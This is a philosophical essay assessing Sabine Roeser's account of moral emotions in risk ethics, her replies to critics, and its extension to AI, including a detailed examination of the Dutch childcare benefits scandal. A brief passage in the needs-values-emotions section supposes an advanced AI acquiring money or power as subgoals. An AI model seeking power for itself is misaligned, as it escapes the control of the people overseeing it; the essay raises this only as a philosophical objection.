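This reply succeeds only by weakening Roeser's claim. She says she argued throughout the book that emotions are important rather than necessary, yet one of its three main claims is that moral emotions are necessary for moral knowledge. The version with "paradigmatically" is easier to defend, but it doesn't show that an official who sets a limit for a pollutant needs to feel anything. The reply also doesn't answer the point about descriptions. Sunstein's law students, for example, offered to pay more to remove the same arsenic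 risk when the description was gruesome.

Hayenhjelm also asks how anyone can tell when a moral emotion is right. Two people who disagree about whether a snake is dangerous can find out whether it is venomous, but they have no comparable test when one sees cruelty where the other sees justice. Roeser recommends compassion as a corrective, but Hayenhjelm doubts that Roeser's theory can show that compassion is the right one.

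Roeser answers that the standard is the moral truth itself, which people can only try to grasp. She says that to do this they need empirical knowledge to establish the facts, and logical reasoning to argue consistently and to generalise. They also need emotions to notice what matters morally, to understand what it means to those affected, and to extend compassion from people close to them to strangers. Each of these capacities is fallible and needs its own kind of check, so observation and logic cannot replace emotional sensitivity.

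Roeser is right that rationalist theories of moral knowledge face the same difficulty. But saying that truth is the standard doesn't tell people how to apply it. The three capacities also differ in how well people can check them. A physicist can compare a thermometer with an instrument that works on another principle, and mathematicians who disagree about a proof can go through it line by line. If people can ultimately check an emotion only against another emotion, those who feel differently may have no neutral place to start.

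Hayenhjelm thinks democracy already provides a better reason than moral insight to include laypeople, because a decision lacks legitimacy if those affected had no part in it. If moral insight were the only reason, one wise adviser with the right emotions could replace the public. Roeser accepts that in theory, but thinks that in practice everyone misses something and different stakeholders notice different things. She insists that these different viewpoints don't imply different moral truths, which would be relativism.

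Her answer works as a supplement to the democratic argument. Alone, it supports including a varied group, but that group could be made up of engineers, nurses and philosophers, with nobody who lives near the plant. The democratic argument gives a reason to include those neighbours even if their emotions are unreliable. Roeser's argument matters more once they are taking part, because it gives organisers a reason to examine what participants feel and why, whereas a purely democratic argument might require only counting votes.

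### Nyholm on moral realism

Nyholm (2020), in *In Evaluating Technological Risks, When and Why Should We Consult Our Emotions?*, begins with residents of Arizona who threw rocks at experimental self-driving cars and slashed their tyres. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian there in 2018, and one man told the New York Times that he did not want to be "their real-world mistake". Nyholm thinks that such people could learn something about the ethics of their situation from their anger and fear, and that a short argument is enough to show why:

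1. Emotions point people towards their values.
2. In ethical reasoning, people should make use of the full range of their values.
3. So in ethical reasoning, people should consult their emotions.

Nothing here requires moral realism, the view that moral truths exist independently of what anyone believes. Roeser's version is especially controversial because she holds that people perceive moral aspects of the world through their emotions. In a survey of users of the website PhilPapers, mostly academic philosophers, 56.4 per cent accepted or leaned towards some form of moral realism. But Nyholm points out that well-known realists such as Derek Parfit and Thomas Scanlon think people discover moral truths through argument, not perception. He argues that practical advice should not depend on a theory that most philosophers reject, though he does not claim that Roeser is wrong.

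In the book, Roeser argues that without moral truths a society "might just as well throw dice or appoint a dictator". Nyholm replies that serious disagreement requires only shared standards for judging arguments. People do not win a dispute by claiming that they perceive the answer or that their opponent perceives badly.

Roeser concedes the main point, that people can accept her claims about emotions and her practical proposals without her realism, but she thinks realism strengthens them. She says that several of the philosophers Nyholm quotes against her offer ridicule instead of arguments, and that others, including Jonathan Dancy and David Enoch, hold views close to hers. She explains that moral truths supervene on empirical ones, which means that two situations cannot differ morally unless they differ factually. Moral perception therefore depends on ordinary facts and is only analogous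 to eyesight. She also argues that good reasoning is not enough, because a person can argue coherently from a false starting point. Her example is a racist who denies that all human beings have equal worth.

Nyholm is right about the practical proposals, since a moderator can ask people what they fear without a view on the nature of moral truth. But Roeser's example of a racist shows a gap in Nyholm's short argument, which appeals to people's own values. A racist's contempt reflects his values quite accurately, and he will reason badly if he draws on all of them. Saying that he is mistaken requires a standard beyond what he happens to value. Parfit's kind of realism could also provide that standard, so the example supports moral truth without supporting the idea that emotions perceive it. Roeser's choice between realism and relativism leaves out this middle position.

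### Steinert on intuitions and training

Steinert asks how basic moral beliefs, intuitions and emotions relate in Roeser's theory. The book compares ethical intuitions with mathematical axioms, which people accept without deriving them from anything else. Steinert thinks that basic moral beliefs are more like axioms than intuitions are, and that emotions are evidence for those beliefs. He then asks why emotions should have a special place if some intuitions are unemotional.

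Roeser replies that the comparison with axioms belongs to the older, rationalist intuitionism, and that her own version relies on the comparison with perception. She equates basic moral beliefs with intuitions, which she thinks are typically emotions. She accepts that purely rational intuitions may exist, but argues that general moral beliefs develop from particular experiences, which tend to be more emotional. For example, people fully understand that agony is bad because they have felt what suffering is like.

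The reply clears up the two comparisons, but the recalcitrant fear is a reason to prefer Steinert's separation of emotion from belief. If an emotion is a belief, the woman near the power station believes both that it is safe and that it is dangerous. If her fear is only evidence, she has evidence she does not accept, which is more ordinary. Roeser's claim about origins also leaves Steinert's question partly open, because a belief that began in emotion may now rest on other grounds.

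Steinert asks how people can cultivate their emotions in practice, and suggests evening classes, school lessons and even virtual reality. Roeser agrees that emotional education belongs in the regular curriculum, and wants it taught both as its own subject and within courses in politics, medicine, economics and technology. She compares it with Aristotle's idea that people acquire good character through habit, much of it in families and schools. Neither offers a way to measure success. Relying on habit is also risky, because families and schools can pass on contempt as easily as compassion.

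### When moral emotions conflict

Suppose that after a terrorist attack, a city plans to install cameras in a neighbourhood where many immigrants live. People elsewhere in the city are afraid and support the plan. The residents are indignant. Both groups have moral emotions, since the supporters feel compassion for possible victims and the residents object to unfair treatment.

Perhaps nobody is mistaken. Roeser holds that a situation can have several morally relevant features. Security and equal treatment may therefore both be at stake, and the city must weigh them. Her four checks can narrow the dispute further. Evidence may show that the neighbourhood has no connection with the attack, or that cameras seldom prevent attacks. Argument may reveal that the supporters would refuse cameras in their own streets. A supporter who listens to a resident may become ashamed of his suspicion.

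The difficult case is a group that passes these tests and still cares less about the residents. Steinert and Roeser discuss the philosopher Mikko Salmela's similar example of a racist group whose members share a contempt for immigrants. Salmela holds that a shared emotion is fitting only if the group's underlying beliefs and values are coherent and its members have not ignored available evidence. This rules out many prejudices, because they usually depend on false beliefs. But Steinert and Roeser concede in a note that someone can be rational in this sense and still be racist.

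Roeser's remaining answer is compassion. In the reply to her critics, she writes that if arguments fail with a racist, an appeal to compassion and to the humanity of the people he despises may succeed. This describes how he might change his mind, but it doesn't explain why the change would be a correction. A demagogue can also change minds by appealing to compassion, for instance by describing victims of crimes that immigrants have committed. Compassion for the residents corrects the supporters' view only if the residents matter as much as anyone else.

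The principle that all people have equal worth therefore settles the matter, and Roeser accepts it as a basic truth that needs no further proof. If she said openly that this principle limits which emotions count as insight, her theory would have a clear answer to the racist, but it would rely more on a general principle than her emphasis on particular cases suggests. If she instead treats equality as one more intuition, which is typically an emotion, the racist can reply that he does not share it. Cost-benefit analysts have the same problem, since they also assume equality when they count every death the same and cannot derive it from their figures.

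## Application to AI, 2021 to 2026

In *Moral Emotions and the Promises and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a conference talk given that October, Roeser (2021) argued, as she had about nuclear power and carbon storage, that moral emotions help people assess how a technology affects justice, fairness, dignity, responsibility and autonomy. She also made a new claim, that human emotions "presumably by definition outperform artificial intelligence" in capacities such as ethical sensitivity and imagination, because these depend on having a body and a place in the world. She concluded that people should think carefully about which tasks to hand to machines and which to keep.

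Either claim can be true without the other. A mother may correctly recognize through her indignation that a benefits algorithm is unfair, even if a better algorithm would treat her more fairly than an official does. And someone may want judges to be human because a court must answer for its rulings, whatever the judges feel. If ethical sensitivity is defined as something only living bodies can have, machines lack it "by definition", but that leaves open whether they can decide well.

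### From needs to emotions

The second claim got a full argument four years later. Danielsen and Roeser (2025), in *Why emotions and works of art are pertinent to the assessment*, call their framework the needs-values-emotions nexus. (Maria Danielsen works at UiT The Arctic University of Norway.) In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Human needs give rise to important human values.
2. Those values give rise to emotions.
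3. AI systems have no body and no needs like ours, so they cannot develop human values or emotions.
4. Good ethical decisions require sensitivity to human values, which depends on having such needs and emotions.
5. So AI may support decisions that affect human values, but it should not replace people in making them.

Danielsen and Roeser take the first premise from the philosopher Soran Reader, who defines needs as requirements without which a being's existence is at risk. People need attachments to others, for example, and so they value trust. The second premise draws on Martha Nussbaum, who holds that emotions are judgements about things that matter to a person's flourishing and that the person does not fully control. Grief, for instance, responds to the value of a close relationship. Danielsen and Roeser add the bodily and motivational side of emotion, which they think Nussbaum underplays.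 Nussbaum objects to building politics on a theory of universal needs, but Danielsen and Roeser point out that she often describes emotions as an acknowledgement of neediness.

The third premise also draws on Nussbaum, who argues that courage is a way of facing death, so a being that cannot die cannot be courageous. Danielsen and Roeser extend this argument to AI, arguing that it has no basis for compassion or care because it has no life to lose. They allow that people might delegate to AI some reasoning about instrumental values, such as economic ones.

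The fourth premise is the weak one, because the nexus explains where values come from but doesn't establish what it takes to recognise them. A doctor who has never needed insulin can see that a diabetic patient needs it. Danielsen and Roeser could answer that the doctor has other needs and can imagine this one from those. But then it becomes an empirical question how much a system could learn from everything people have written about their needs.

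The premise is also in some tension with Roeser's moral realism. If moral truths don't depend on what anyone believes, a being without human needs might discover some of them by argument, as Parfit thinks people do. Roeser had already told Hayenhjelm that people can reason about ethics in the abstract without emotion.

A reviewer raised a different objection, that an AI system may have needs because it requires data to exist. Danielsen and Roeser reply that a car "needs" fuel in the same sense, and that the need belongs to the people who want to travel. They then consider advanced systems that pursue subgoals, such as acquiring money or power to reduce crime. They concede that subgoals would play the same role for the AI as needs do for humans. But they insist that any resulting values would be neither moral nor concerned with flourishing, and that the subgoals make sense only by reference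 to the human purposes behind them.

This concession changes the third premise from "AI has no needs" to "AI has no needs like ours". The point about human purposes is also less decisive than it looks, because the origin of a need does not determine whose need it is. Nobody chose to get hungry, yet a person's hunger is her own. A system that sought power for itself would be a reason for caution, but the problem would be that it had the wrong values, whereas the original argument was that it had none.

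### Good answers, understanding and feeling

Danielsen and Roeser write that AI cannot "genuinely" reason according to human values, but the word conflates three abilities, which are giving a good moral answer, understanding the case and feeling something about it. A language model would give a good moral answer if it read the file of a mother who forgot to sign a childcare contract and recommended that she keep her benefit. To understand the case, it would also have to change its advice if the contract turned out to be a forgery, and keep the same advice if only the mother's surname were different. To feel anything, it would have to be troubled by what might happen to her.

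Each ability requires different evidence. To test a model's answers, people can compare its advice with a human adviser's without knowing which is which. To test understanding, at least in the sense of responding to the right reasons, researchers can change one fact at a time across many cases. Feeling is much harder to establish. Internal states that corresponded to fear or compassion and altered a model's decisions would serve some of an emotion's functions, but they would not show that the model felt either emotion.

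On Roeser's theory, guilt without pangs is not genuine guilt, so a machine's states would not count as emotions if they lacked such feelings. But she values emotions largely for the insight they give, and a state without pangs that reliably picked out unfairness would provide much of what a decision needs. The lack of pangs might still matter in other ways, for example to whether the machine could be sorry.

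The nexus is therefore mainly an argument about feeling, but its practical conclusion depends heavily on the quality of the answers. Roeser's reply to Hayenhjelm offers a possible link between the two. She wrote that someone who had learned ethics only from a book would probably judge particular situations badly. A language model resembles such a person in some respects. If Roeser is right, models should state general principles well but judge particular cases badly, as Damasio's patients did, and researchers can test whether they do. Danielsen and Roeser collected no data and do not discuss such tests. If models pass them, the case for human decision makers would have to rest on something else, such as a citizen's right to an explanation from someone accountable for the decision.

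### What the benefits model did

Danielsen and Roeser's main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud. Some families lost their homes, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. Danielsen and Roeser write that the authorities built an AI system on racist assumptions, and that it singled out families with dual citizenship, who had to repay enormous sums after tiny mistakes. Official investigations confirm the discrimination but describe a much smaller role for the system.

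The benefit dates from 2005. The tax office paid it in advance, based on parents' own estimates of their income, and usually checked later. In 2012 it began planning to catch errors before payment, and it chose the consultancy Deloitte to design a model. The Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes how the pilot was rushed. On 21 April 2013 a television programme reported on benefit fraud involving people from Bulgaria. Four days later senior officials decided to speed up the work. Staff developed, tested and launched the model between 27 and 30 April, and nobody carried out a data protection assessment.

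*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how the model worked. The model compared each new or changed application with past examples of correct and incorrect ones, using dozens of indicators, such as the distance between the home and the nursery. It gave each application a score between 0 and 1. Staff checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand but could not see why they had scored so high. Staff could hold back a payment and ask for documents before deciding.

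One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The tax office used it until October 2018, and the authority judged this discriminatory. Dual nationality was not an indicator, because the model treated a parent with a Dutch and a Moroccan passport simply as Dutch. Danielsen and Roeser get this wrong, though the mistake is understandable because the office kept records of dual nationality in another system, and its anti-fraud team searched them. The blacklist they mention was also separate from the model. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) reports that it named 270,000 people and covered more than benefits.

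The inquiry also found that the tax office had not tested whether the indicators were valid and did not correct for bias, so the model kept selecting the same groups for checks: people of non-Dutch origin, people on low incomes and single mothers. Officials used the model to fight fraud, although its purpose was to find mistakes. So many records of its inputs and results were missing that the committee could not reconstruct how it had worked.

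### Where the harm came from

A high score led to a check, and the worst damage came from the repayment demands that could follow. The law had no hardship clause, and the tax office interpreted it as all or nothing. A missing signature or a wrong date of birth could cancel the entire benefit, and the parent then had to repay everything, sometimes more than €100,000. A mother who had received €15,000 but failed to pay €300 of her own share of the costs could owe the full €15,000.

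Officials made this worse. For a time they had instructions to label anyone who owed more than €3,000 as guilty of intent or gross negligence without investigating, which barred those people from getting a personal payment plan. The tax office regularly told judges that parents would get such a plan when they would not. It also had a financial motive because, as Amnesty International notes, it had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of looking for them.

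The courts offered little protection. The highest court for these cases, a division of the Council of State, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019 and overturned the lower-court rulings that departed from it. It then changed its position, although the law had not changed. The Tweede Kamer's inquiry concludes that a milder reading had always been possible.

The model is hard to blame for most of this, because the first large repayment demands came between 2008 and 2010, more than two years before it existed. Parents could also be selected for a check by a cruder rule, which covered everyone who received more than €20,000 a year. In practice this rule caught the parents with the lowest incomes, because the state paid most of their costs. A parent selected by that rule could have lost everything over a signature even without the model. If the repayment rule had been proportionate,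 parents would still have suffered delays and discrimination with the model in use, but far fewer would have faced ruin.

### What the case supports

Danielsen and Roeser argue that a compassionate perspective could have alerted officials to the injustice. This is plausible, and it supports the claim that emotions help people judge AI. The inquiry's title means "blind to people and law", and its preface says that things sometimes went differently because brave individuals took risks. But emotion probably also helped to launch the model. The uproar over the Bulgarian case was presumably indignation at cheating, which is as much a moral emotion as compassion, and it hurried officials into finishing their work in a weekend. The indignation was justified insofar as criminals really had defrauded the state, but it was wrongly extended to people who had filled in a form badly.

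The case is much weaker support for keeping moral decisions with humans, because humans made the moral decisions in it. The model estimated how likely an application was to contain errors. People wrote the repayment rules, stopped the payments, applied the labels and upheld the results in court, and all of them had needs, values and emotions. Even the indicators came from the staff's years of experience in the job. Danielsen and Roeser fairly sum up the problem as "moral garbage in, moral garbage out", but by that description the fault lies with the people who supplied the input.

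They could reply that the organisation stifled its employees' emotions. An internal memo from 2009 does mention unrest among staff who sensed that something was wrong in certain cases but were not allowed to depart from their instructions. The inquiry does not make clear whether they sensed injustice or fraud. Either way, they lacked discretion, and rules can remove discretion even when no computer is involved.

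Danielsen and Roeser have a better argument that does not depend on the nexus. They object to predicting what an individual will do from a group's record, and say that acting on such predictions undermines the presumption of innocence. The inquiry is less strict and holds that risk-based checks can work if officials test the indicators, apply safeguards and also check some people at random. Much depends on what happens to the people selected. Ten minutes of paperwork is a nuisance for someone wrongly selected, but stopping her payments already punishes her.

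### An imagined debate about the model

Danielsen and Roeser recommend emotional deliberation about AI, but they don't describe any public debate that has used it. To illustrate the questions it might have raised, suppose that in April 2013 the tax office had brought together parents, childminders, its own staff and the model's designers under Roeser and Pesch's guidelines.

The moderator asks an official who is furious about the Bulgarian case what exactly angers him, and he says people who invent claims. If he would not be as angry with a mother who forgot to sign a contract, his anger is no reason to take back her whole benefit. A father born in Ghana says he is afraid that the office will pick him. When the moderator asks what would make him less afraid, he says he could accept a check if the office chose people by lot and told them so. He fears unequal treatment and secrecy more than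 the check itself. The moderator then asks the designers how they would feel if they had to repay two years of childcare at once. That question leads to the repayment rule, which people working only on the model had little reason to discuss.

The meeting could not have shown whether the indicators predicted errors, because that requires a statistical test. Its participants would also have needed the power to delay the launch.

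### An audio play about sight

Danielsen and Roeser argue that art can show what AI lacks and provoke emotions that help people judge it. Their example is *The Invention and Conclusion of the Eye* (2017), an audio play by the Norwegian artist Toril Johannessen. In the play, a scientist called Mx is writing an encyclopaedia article on the evolution and future of the eye, with the help of a language-learning computer model named Triple Star. The model stores whatever Mx tells it, but when she tries to discuss something or asks a question, it only repeats what she said earlier.

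Mx predicts an age of "clear sight", in which technology lets the brain form images without the eyes. She expects that people will see the world as it must be according to calculation, that everyone will see the same thing, and that the eye will gradually retreat. This delights her, because she regards personal viewpoints as a fog of opinion.

Danielsen and Roeser think the play lets listeners evaluate giving up their own point of view in exchange for certainty, prediction and objectivity. Listeners can imagine the exchange and notice whether it makes them curious or uneasy. Fear of losing something central to being human would draw their attention to a value, and through that value to a need. Danielsen and Roeser read the play as showing that the ideal of pure objectivity leads to absurdity. They connect the play with brain implants, the Metaverse and facial recognition, although Johannessen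 has not said which technologies she had in mind.

The play serves the second purpose better than the first. A listener who dislikes Mx's future has learned something about what she values, and can ask whether a real technology threatens it. But Triple Star echoes its user because Johannessen wrote it that way, so its behaviour is not evidence of what real language models can do. Danielsen and Roeser also rely on their own interpretation and report no listeners' reactions.

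### Nuclear weapons and living with existential risk

In *The Existential Risks of Nuclear Weapons*, Roeser (2026) discusses mutually assured destruction, the doctrine that no state will start a nuclear war because retaliation would destroy both sides. She calls this reasoning hyperrational and doubts that it is infallible. A leader under attack might care enough about humanity to accept defeat, though no government can say so without weakening the deterrent. She wants care, compassion and a feeling of responsibility to guide politicians and weapons designers.

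She also recalls false alarms in which people judged an apparent attack to be a technical fault and so helped to prevent a war. These cases support leaving some decisions to humans better than the benefits scandal does. But Roeser does not apply them to AI, and the people involved may have relied more on reasoning than on emotion.

Roeser mentions AI in a single sentence, alongside climate change, as another existential risk, meaning one that threatens humanity as a whole. She writes that people must be aware of such risks to act on them, but must also ignore them to go on living, because constant awareness would make everything else seem pointless. She does not argue here that AI is dangerous on that scale. But her remark complicates the idea that emotions help people judge AI's risks, since people may be unable to sustain the emotion that fits a catastrophe. Someone therefore has to keep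 raising the subject, a task Roeser gives to ethicists.
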